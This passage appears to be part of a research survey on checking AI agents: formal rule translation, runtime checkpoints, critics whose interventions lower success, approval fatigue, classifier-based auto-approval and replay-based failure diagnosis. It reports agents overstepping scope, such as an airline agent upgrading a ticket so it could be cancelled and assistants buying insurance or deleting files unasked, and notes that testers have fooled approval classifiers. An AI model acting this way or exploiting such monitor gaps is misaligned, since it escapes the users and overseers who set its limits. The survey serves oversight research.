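A proof about a plan is only as reliable as the formal rules it uses, and most of those rules have to be translated from ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. Its output had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

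These figures come from older models and concern task descriptions, not safety rules. For translations into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, Dantas and colleagues report accuracy between 44.4% and 86.11%, depending on how the translator resolved ambiguities. A verifier can't detect translation errors because it checks plans only against the formula, not against what the author meant.

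He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules, then checked the drafts against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark. They still had to fix wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones when they audited their results.

The published formulas still appear to have some gaps. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formulas require the flight to be cancelled or delayed and the amount to be $100 or $50 per passenger, but they don't match each amount to its event. As printed, they would let the agent pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

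The 33 retail rules also leave out the customer's confirmation, because He and colleagues wrote rules only for conditions that a program can check from the tool calls, and customers confirm in conversation. Davis's agent could therefore file her return without asking her and break none of the rules. The shop could fix this by adding a tool that asks the customer to confirm and records the answer, and a rule that requires a "yes" before any refund.

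Permitted steps can also combine to defeat a rule. In one airline run without a guardrail, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit, although He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But none of the published rules forbids the upgrade, and the cancellation rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and checked for flown flights could apparently still cancel it.

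Schneider suggests finding such errors by working out what a formal rule implies and testing it on particular scenarios. The shop could run its rules on past refunds that staff have judged, including some that followed every written step but were wrong.

### Tools that don't match their description

Verification also depends on each tool doing what its postcondition specifies. Soteria checks this while the agent runs. For example, if a cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run because its proof relied on a false assumption, but the tool has already acted by then. Soteria also misses failures that a tool wrongly reports as successes, because the reported result matches the postcondition.

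A rule can also cover fewer actions than its author intended. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if "send" includes every way the program can send information. In the shop, the agent emailed a link, so a rule against emailing customer files would miss the leak if it covered only attachments.

### Checking again when the plan changes

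A plan is easiest to check in advance when people have written the procedure. *Agentproof* (Dantas et al., 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph of states and transitions from a developer's code before anyone uses the agent. The tool looks for dead ends, unreachable exits and paths that break rules. Of 18 example workflows the researchers built, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The tool can check a graph of 5,000 nodes in under a second. However, it can't verify a plan that the agent makes up as it goes.

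Agent-C, another system in their review, suits improvised plans better. It applies rules about the order of calls while the model is writing each call, and steers the model towards one that complies. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. But it checks only the next call, so it could still let the agent file the bottle's return before dealing with the lamp.

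Soteria falls between the two because it writes and verifies a new plan after each customer message. On the airline tasks, this raised the average cost with GPT-5.4-mini from $0.03 to $0.125. Planning typically took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model, and less than eight seconds in 99% of cases.

A plan can also leave a choice open until the agent has more information. For example, it can have the model select flights during the run, on the condition that they have enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition will hold, and Soteria checks it when the model selects the flights. If the model's selections keep failing the condition, Soteria halts the run.

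Sometimes the agent discovers that it needs a tool its plan didn't include. *ToolFence* (2026) proposes that the agent request permission for that tool instead of abandoning the task. The permission limits where the tool's inputs may come from, and the system checks those limits on every use. For example, a payment tool might accept an account number only from the invoice, so that an attacker's message couldn't redirect the money.

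The check on a new plan has to account for what the agent has already done. Suppose Davis asks about the lamp only after the agent has returned her bottle. A plan to return the lamp contains one return, so it passes the shop's rule if the verifier starts with an empty log, but fails if the log includes the bottle's return. In He and colleagues' method, each proof starts with an empty log. SpecMonitor keeps the earlier calls and could block the second return, but by then the agent may have promised Davis a refund. If the shop starts each new proof from the real log, the agent can tell her straight away that it can't take the lamp back.

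## When does intervening make an agent do worse?

All the checks described so far interrupt the agent when they flag a problem. The agent then has to revise its call, change its plan or wait for a person. Sometimes this rescues a task that was heading for failure, but it can also ruin one that was going well. So even a check that predicts failure well can lower the number of tasks an agent completes.

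### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the *critic*, to predict at each step whether an agent would fail its task. The training data was 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded. On tasks that were not in its training data, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time it would give a random step from a failed run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect critic would score 1.

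When the critic estimated the risk of failure at above 60%, the researchers either undid the agent's last action, restored its surroundings and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. They tried both methods with the critic's raw risk scores and with scores corrected for overconfidence, which made four variants. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

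The tasks came from HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several documents), GAIA (research with web and software tools) and ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
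| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Even with the best variant, MiniMax-M2.1 scored about 26 points lower on HotPotQA and 30 points lower on GAIA than it did without intervention. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be due to chance. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on household tasks that it almost always failed, and this is near the limit of what the test could detect.

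Interventions did almost all their damage in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. For example, the agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It had the answer at once, but after the first intervention it started a search, which set off more interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

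A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because it measures only how well the critic ranks steps. A critic could rank every failing run above every successful one and still score them all above 60%. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B received three interventions on 78 of them, although it had failed only 42 when left alone. So it received three interventions on at least 36 questions that it could answer by itself.

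Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to interruption rather than the critic's accuracy. The excess interventions suggest that the trigger was also part of the problem, but their other tests partly support their conclusion. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, no threshold from 40% to 90% restored the success rate the agent had without the critic. At the 60% threshold, the critic did little better than random interventions at the same rate (51% against 49%). Even a perfect critic that interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail would have added four to eight points.

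### From undoing an action to refusing it

Both interventions came after the agent's action had run, so neither is a checkpoint. Undoing the action comes closer, since it returns the agent to the same choice, as a refusal would. But the critic was predicting whether the whole task would fail, while a checkpoint usually tests whether one call breaks a rule. A checkpoint can also name the rule that the call broke, but the critic's standard warning gave no reason.

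In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested refusing an agent's calls before they run. Their detector looks for details the agent has made up, such as a travel date the user never gave, and blocks any call that contains them. They gave a small model 500 tasks in which a simulated user left out information, and compared a refusal that only mentioned a hallucination with one that named the invented detail.

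| Response to an invented detail | Executed details that were correct | Required details that the agent executed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| Refusal without the detail | 66.1% | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| Refusal naming the detail | 69.8% | 54.4% | 22.1% |

The vague refusal made the agent's actions more accurate but left more of the required work undone, partly because the agent kept guessing new values. A refusal that named the missing detail restored nearly all of that work. Refusals can disrupt an agent too, but here even the vague ones raised the number of completed tasks. The conditions were favourable, because the agent usually failed without help and could ask the user for the missing information.

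The content of the message seems to matter in coding as well. In *RIPPLE* (2026), coding agents restarted from identical points, and only the critique they received differed. Compared with no critique, a specific diagnosis raised the recovery rate by 23.1 percentage points, a generic critique of the same length raised it by 2.2, and a critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2.

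A more detailed warning doesn't always help, though. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without any intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Unlike a model guessing at its own mistake, a checkpoint based on a database lookup can give a reason that is known to be true.

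### When intervention breaks even

Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a short formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when nobody intervenes. Let *r* be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention then saves *pr* of all tasks and ruins (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

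*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* is greater than *d* − *pd*. Adding *pd* to both sides and dividing by *r* + *d* gives the condition

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

In a trial on household tasks with Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of failures (*r*) and ruined about 56% of successes (*d*). The agent failed 89% of the tasks, which is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Out of 100 tasks, intervention would rescue about 10.7 of the 89 failures and ruin about 6.2 of the 11 successes, for a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

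If an agent fails only 40 of every 100 tasks, with the same *r* and *d*, intervention rescues 4.8 of the 40 failures and ruins 33.6 of the 60 successes, so success falls by about 29 points. This is only an illustration, because a better agent would probably respond differently to interruption. Still, a check that helps a weak agent can do less for a more reliable one. On telecom tasks, the decision gate JevAct helped Claude Opus 4.6 far more than it helped the stronger Opus 5.5.

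If a check never spoils a run that would have succeeded, *d* is zero and so is the threshold. The check can only help, even if the agent rarely fails. This favours fixed rules with almost no false alarms, such as Althoubi's syntax test for commands, over a critic's general warning that something is wrong.

### Testing an intervention on 50 tasks

A developer needs to measure *r* and *d* before using the formula. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run once without the intervention and once with it. The developer counts the failures that became successes and the successes that became failures, calculates the threshold, and turns the intervention on only if *p* is safely above it. The household figures come from such a pilot, with 50 tasks. It predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a small gain.

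Such a small pilot can easily be wrong. Only about five of 50 household tasks succeed without intervention, so the estimate of *d* depends on those few cases. If *r* were really 7% instead of 12%, the threshold would be 89% and the gain would disappear. The researchers also haven't shown that results from one kind of task predict results on another. Their counts of 61 rescued and 62 ruined tasks for MiniMax-M2.1 across HotPotQA and GAIA can't produce the reported losses of 26 and 30 points, so the success rates are safer evidence.

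Luck also affects the counts, since an agent that attempts a task twice may fail once and succeed once without any intervention. To remove most of this variation, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, copied an agent's state partway through a household task and let both copies continue, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. They had made some of the agent's observations outdated and withheld others, and they gave one copy a fresh look at its surroundings.

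They used these pairs to train a program that decides when a fresh look is worthwhile. It estimates *p*₀, the chance of success if the agent simply continues, and *p*₁, the chance after a fresh look. It then computes

(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − *λp*₀(1 − *p*₁)

The first part is high when the agent is likely to fail alone and succeed with help. The second part is high when help is likely to spoil a success, and *λ* sets its weight. When *λ* is 1, the expression equals *p*₁ − *p*₀. In 300 test runs, intervening only when both this score and the estimated risk of error were high enough raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, a difference of nine runs. The program never interrupted the runs in which the observations were correct.

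A developer who counts only recoveries can greatly overestimate how much an intervention helps, because agents often correct themselves. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that sends targeted corrections to coding agents, and reports a 91% recovery rate after a single correction. A language model judged those recoveries, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many agents would have recovered anyway.

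If *d* is larger than *r*, Vasudev and colleagues suggest leaving the agent alone, running the task several times and choosing the best result. On HotPotQA, always choosing the better of two runs would have added 7 to 11 points. This works better for drafting an email than for issuing a refund, because running the refund task twice could pay the customer twice.

### Failures that cost more than others

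The formula counts every failure equally. But a ticket that a refund agent leaves undone may only take someone a few minutes to finish, while a customer account it wrongly deletes may be impossible to restore.

Suppose the agent completes 900 of its 1,000 tickets a month. A checkpoint lowers this to 870, and staff handle the extra 30 at $8 each, which costs $240. Without the checkpoint, the agent deletes an account by mistake about once a month, which costs $5,000. If the checkpoint prevents four out of five such deletions, it saves an average of $4,000 a month, so it is well worth having even though the agent completes fewer tickets.

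The results of a 50-ticket pilot would favor removing the check. The pilot would have only a 5% chance of including even one of these deletions, so if it detected anything, it would be the fall in success. To measure protection against rare harms, the shop has to plant dangerous actions and see whether the check stops them. It could also set *λ* below 1 in Xiao and colleagues' formula, so that preventing a failure counts for more than spoiling a success.

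### People who approve almost everything

Recent evidence suggests that people often don't read what they approve, yet many businesses would rely on a person to approve an agent's most dangerous actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands.

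Anthropic measured missed dangers directly by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called *approval fatigue*.

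The testers were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. Even so, if people approve 86% of obviously dangerous commands, their approval is weak evidence that an action was right. A developer who used approval as a training reward would have much the same problem as the shop with its "resolved" flag.

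Fatigue isn't the only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

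| How participants gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Decided only on actions a model flagged | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who saw all 18 prompts approved the least, so the number of prompts was not the whole problem. Those who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes when asked. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the initial random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Some participants may have approved the extra actions because they found them useful.

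A prompt can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts did not explain what the command would do to the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever that script contains. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based their decisions partly on whether they could undo an action, and the study recommends that prompts show this.

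Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who grows less careful with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. The paper didn't study real reviewers, but companies have reached a similar view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Microsoft argued for asking people only about actions with high impact or uncertainty.

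### Replacing prompts with sandboxes and classifiers

OpenAI reduced the number of approval prompts in its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox, a restricted area on the user's computer where Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent now decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox, which users previously had to decide themselves.

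In one example of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the old system, a user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reviewer rarely interrupts, so it has few chances to disrupt good work, and it gives a reason when it refuses.

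In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had gone too far in trying to help. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by instructions an attacker had hidden in the agent's material, a figure for which OpenAI combined three categories. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands. It also can't detect a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox.

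Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code likewise leaves most approvals to a model. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. Anthropic said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

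Few people seem to review that carefully. When Anthropic tested the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its study, the classifier blocked 89% and didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, so different kinds of work may explain part of this gap.

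The 89% figure covers only clearly dangerous commands. Results were much worse when an action was wrong only because it went beyond what the user intended. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately vague requests. One request was to delete old files for a range of tickets, without specifying whose files. The approvers allowed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that exceeded the intended scope.

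They had little chance of doing better, because 132 of the 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared in neither the requests nor the earlier tool outputs. A stronger model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of Claude Code's approvals, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer the more detailed review requests and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of 224 actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

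Stating the permitted scope in the request worked far better. For the same recorded actions, it lowered the share of excessive actions approved from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product, and the share of permitted actions blocked from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks in full with these instructions, none proposed an excessive action. Claude Code left the files and other targets in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. The scope statements came from the answer key, so a real user's instructions would probably be less complete, but an agent that is told its limits at the start still needs fewer interruptions.

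### A gate that caught nothing new

An accurate checkpoint can also add nothing, if another check would have caught the same mistakes. *The Tax on the Happy Path* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate for code written by AI agents. To merge a change into the main version of an app called Zabriskie, an agent first had to file a permit stating which files it would change, how risky the change was and which tests supported it. Riskier changes also needed a proof file with the results of those tests.

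Meiklejohn reviewed the last 100 automated check runs, about a week of work, and found that the gate had blocked four. Each time, one of the listed tests had failed, and the project's ordinary test jobs had failed for the same reason. The gate had never blocked a change for touching files outside its permit or for misusing the risk levels.

Each update to the main version also invalidated the proof file, so the agent had to run the tests again. This could happen five or six times for one change, most often when the project was busiest. An earlier post, *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), describes a change that passed the gate with correct paperwork and then left every page of the app blank. Meiklejohn had to bypass the gate to restore the old version, because going through it would have taken ten minutes during the outage. A week after that post, Meiklejohn removed the gate.

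This is one person's count on one project. A gate that makes a unique catch in 3% of runs could still make none in 100 runs, and the agents may have kept to their permits because they knew the gate would check. But the count is easy to repeat. The refund shop could list every payment its checkpoint has refused and look up how many the payment system would have rejected anyway.

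## What can checks after execution do that checkpoints cannot?

Looking up what happened to each refused payment is a check after execution. A checkpoint cannot do this because it runs before there is an outcome. A later check can use the outcome, the rest of the run and every other recorded run. With a test copy of the shop, it can also show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

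### From a complaint to a tested correction

Suppose Mei Davis writes to say that she received $45.04 for her water bottle instead of $54.04. To diagnose the failure, the shop would:

1. Collect the record, including the messages, the tool calls, their results and the state of the database before each call.
2. Name the decisive step, which is the one that turned the run into a failure.
3. Propose a different action for that step.
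4. Test the proposal by replay in its test copy.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides the upkeep of agents into similar stages: monitoring, detecting anomalies, finding the root cause, and resolving the problem.

Most early research focused on the second step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it while leaving the earlier steps unchanged would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. The refund agent might have misread the price at step 4 and sent the wrong refund at step 9. Correcting either error would have given Davis the right amount, so the decisive error is the one at step 4.

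Zhang and colleagues found these steps without rerunning anything. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs of 184 failures and agreed on a label for each failure, although each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best automatic method at the time picked the same step as the experts in 14.2% of cases.

Labels like these turned out to be a poor test. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, labelled three sets of τ-bench failures and tried a rule that always names the last step without reading the run. The rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on the three sets, and beat every real method they tested on them. Most of the agents had given up and passed the customer to a person rather than taken a fatal step, so by convention the label fell near the end. On failures where replay could confirm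 a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

The rule was right only 12% of the time on the harder half of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, though the benchmark's own best method had been right only about 9% of the time.

### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) dropped the labels and scored each diagnosis by replay. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, uses a simulated retailer with customers, orders, refunds, stock and email. Small models worked on tasks where one overlooked fact changes the right answer, such as a memo that moves the promised delivery dates because of a strike. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. That left 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps.

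A diagnosing model read the whole run and learned that it had failed, but not why. It then named one step and one replacement action. The program restored the retailer to the moment before that step, ran the replacement, and let the original agent continue, five times over. As a control, which the researchers call a placebo, it did the same with the action the agent had originally taken. The score is

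causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

The placebo accounts for recoveries that would have happened anyway. In it, the program replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task may also succeed without correcting the original fault, because the agent may take a different path through the task.

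The 13 models tested scored between +32.3 and +51.3 percentage points, with Grok 4.7 the highest (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between models survived correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired. Naming the last step no longer helped, and forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to do so lowered its score from +45.2 to +28.1.

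One case shows how exact a diagnosis has to be. An agent had paid a customer the right compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email, at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose step 42 and changed a correct refund amount. All five continuations then failed, although three had succeeded with the original refund. A benchmark that allowed for near misses would have given this diagnosis some credit.

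### The same models before and after the fact

Canale and Soulis also used the models as checkpoints. Acting as a live supervisor, the model followed a recorded run and saw each irreversible action before it ran, including all refunds, cancellations and emails. It could replace one action per run and did not know how the run would end. To measure false alarms, the researchers mixed 25 successful runs in with the 62 failures.

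Four models took both roles. The table gives their causal repair on the 62 failures, in percentage points, with differences calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | After the run | Live | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
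| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse live. The other three models may also have done better or worse live, because their intervals are wide enough to include a gap of several points in either direction.

In 90% of its valid diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step where it could also have intervened live, so its gap did not come from having fewer places to act. Its live interventions tended to come early, and in 81% of them it told the agent to read something, compared with less than half for the other supervisors. The agent could read the document and still make the same mistake later. Once a run is known to have failed, a model can put its correction where the mistake is.

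False alarms did little harm. Each of the five live supervisors intervened in one to eight of the 25 successful runs, and the agents almost always finished the task anyway, unlike the agents that Vasudev and colleagues' critic interrupted.

The results in the two columns would not be equally useful in a real shop. A live supervisor replaces a bad refund before any money moves. The later diagnosis gets its +45.2 in a simulation whose entire state is stored as data. Before each test, the program repeated the recorded actions from the start and confirmed that every result matched the original exactly. If the diagnosis named step 20, the refunds and emails from steps 21 to 60 were erased. A shop can rewind a test copy of its system this way, but it can't rewind its customers' bank accounts.

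Some failures can be repaired late without undoing the agent's changes, because the agent left out a step that someone can still take. Naagarajan and Streif measured how often this is so by checking, after each of the agent's changes, whether the reference solution could still produce the right result. For a small Llama model on τ-bench, it still could at the end of 530 of 596 failures. For GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the agent had made the right result unreachable in 87% of failures. So a late diagnosis could often lead straight to a repair in the first setting, but rarely in the second without undoing changes.

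The ReplayRCA results also come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis looked for failures by a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three that recurred, and all three usually went away on restarting. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about failures that happen only once.

### Noticing the failure, and making the lesson last

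In ReplayRCA, the diagnosing models were told that the run had failed. In the shop, someone has to notice the failure before it can be diagnosed. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a run with earlier successful ones, using the model's internal activity, its text and any tool errors. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures.

If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector raises 32 real alarms and 95 false ones. If only 10 fail, about one alarm in 17 is real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs a person reads first.

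Once the shop has a diagnosis, it can also put it in the prompt for a new attempt. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 83 banking tasks that an agent had failed. Retrying without a diagnosis repaired 22. Including a diagnosis at the start of each new attempt raised this to 39, and adding a monitor that repeated the corrections during the run raised it to 49.

The monitor helped because agents did not keep following the diagnosis's instructions. In half of 173 new attempts across three kinds of task, the agent had broken at least one instruction by the 13th tool call. Here the check after the run produced the right instructions, but the agent needed the monitor during the run to keep following them.

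Each attempt at these benchmark tasks started from a clean database. For a real customer, the results of the first attempt would have remained in place while the agent made its second.

### What no single run reveals

Some faults show up only when many runs are compared. Suppose the shop makes 900 refunds a month, with an average of $40 and a standard deviation of $25, and the average rises gradually to $44 over half a year. No checkpoint would stop a $44 refund, but comparing the first and last months would show that the rise is very unlikely to be chance. The standard error of a monthly average is $25/√900, or $0.83, and the standard error of the difference between two months is $1.18, so the 95% confidence interval for the $4 rise is about $1.70 to $6.30.

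The shop can't tell from the averages whether the agent has changed or customers have started returning more expensive goods. To find out, it could give the agent the same 200 old tickets every month in its test copy. Since the tickets stay the same, a lasting change in the refunds would suggest a change in the agent, its notes or its tools.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Naagarajan and Streif simulated a changing agent by varying how randomly it chose its words. Their detector's AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Updating the detector with the changed agent's successful runs brought it back to 0.814. Updating makes sense for catching failures, but a shop that updated its baseline every month would slowly come to treat $44 as normal, so it should also keep the original baseline.

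Faults can also come from how different agents' changes interact. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2026) describes a team of coding agents removing an outdated feature from a web framework. One agent deletes a value that another agent's code still reads, and two agents change the same test file. Each agent finishes its own task correctly, and the fault shows up only when someone tests the merged code.

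When Mraz and colleagues ran this task with the agents working in parallel, it took about 40% less time but produced errors. They then gave the failed plan, which a person had written, to a planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The revised plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing the work one step at a time. Mraz and colleagues propose building software that tracks what each agent reads and writes, which could catch such conflicts before the merge, but in their experiment the planner relied on the failure to know what to look for.

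Checks after execution can reveal mistakes in the checkpoint's own rule. If a shop allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but someone has written the rule as 30 days from the order, the checkpoint will refuse valid returns and its reports will show no errors. Like a plan verifier, it can only compare actions with the rule it was given. A reviewer who compares a few months of refusals with the delivery dates would find the mistake quickly.

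Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, studied a system with a broken check of this sort. The system reviewed sets of accounting documents for 120 invented companies, and the researchers had planted one error in each of 100 sets. One component was supposed to compare the documents in a set, but a faulty connection kept it from receiving the other documents, and it passed every set. Another component read every document as if it were an invoice.

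Monitors reviewed the records of all 220 runs and produced 10,453 findings. About 46 per run came from the invoice mistake, and this count hardly varied between runs, which suggested that the fault was in the system rather than the documents. But the findings looked the same whether or not a set contained a planted error, because the system's own defects obscured the errors it was meant to catch.

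The study is weak evidence that monitors find what matters in practice. The researchers already knew about both defects, and 220 of the 243 findings that the system rated serious came from hidden files that their simulator had counted by mistake. The study does suggest an easy test for the refund shop. If a checkpoint has passed everything for a month, the shop should send it a few refunds known to be wrong.

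### Acting first and checking the result

All of these checks leave the original action in place. A bolder proposal is to let the agent act, then check the result and undo the action if it was wrong. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it much easier to judge a result than the code or command that will produce it. They suggest that you can probably judge a cake better by tasting it than by checking the recipe. They concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

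Patil and colleagues' argument fits the evidence on approval prompts, since someone who can't tell what a script will do may easily see that it has emptied a folder. Checking after execution also helps with feedback, which they don't discuss. The shop can learn from the outcome of an action that ran, even if it was then undone, but a refused action has no outcome to learn from. *GoEX* describes a design, however, and reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of review.

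The design rests on undo and on limits to the damage. For undo, GoEX offers two methods:

- **Reversal:** The program pairs each action with an opposite one, such as sending a chat message and deleting it. A language model can propose the opposite action, and GoEX can try out a pair for a database or a folder in an isolated copy first.
- **Versioning:** The program keeps the earlier state. For files it uses Git, a tool that records every version. For databases it leaves the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the changes.

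Reversal uses fewer resources and lets other people keep using the database, but the model may get the opposite action wrong. Versioning guarantees that the action can be undone, in the case of databases because no change becomes permanent until a person has approved the result. In effect, the user is a checkpoint, but one who sees the result before deciding whether to keep it.

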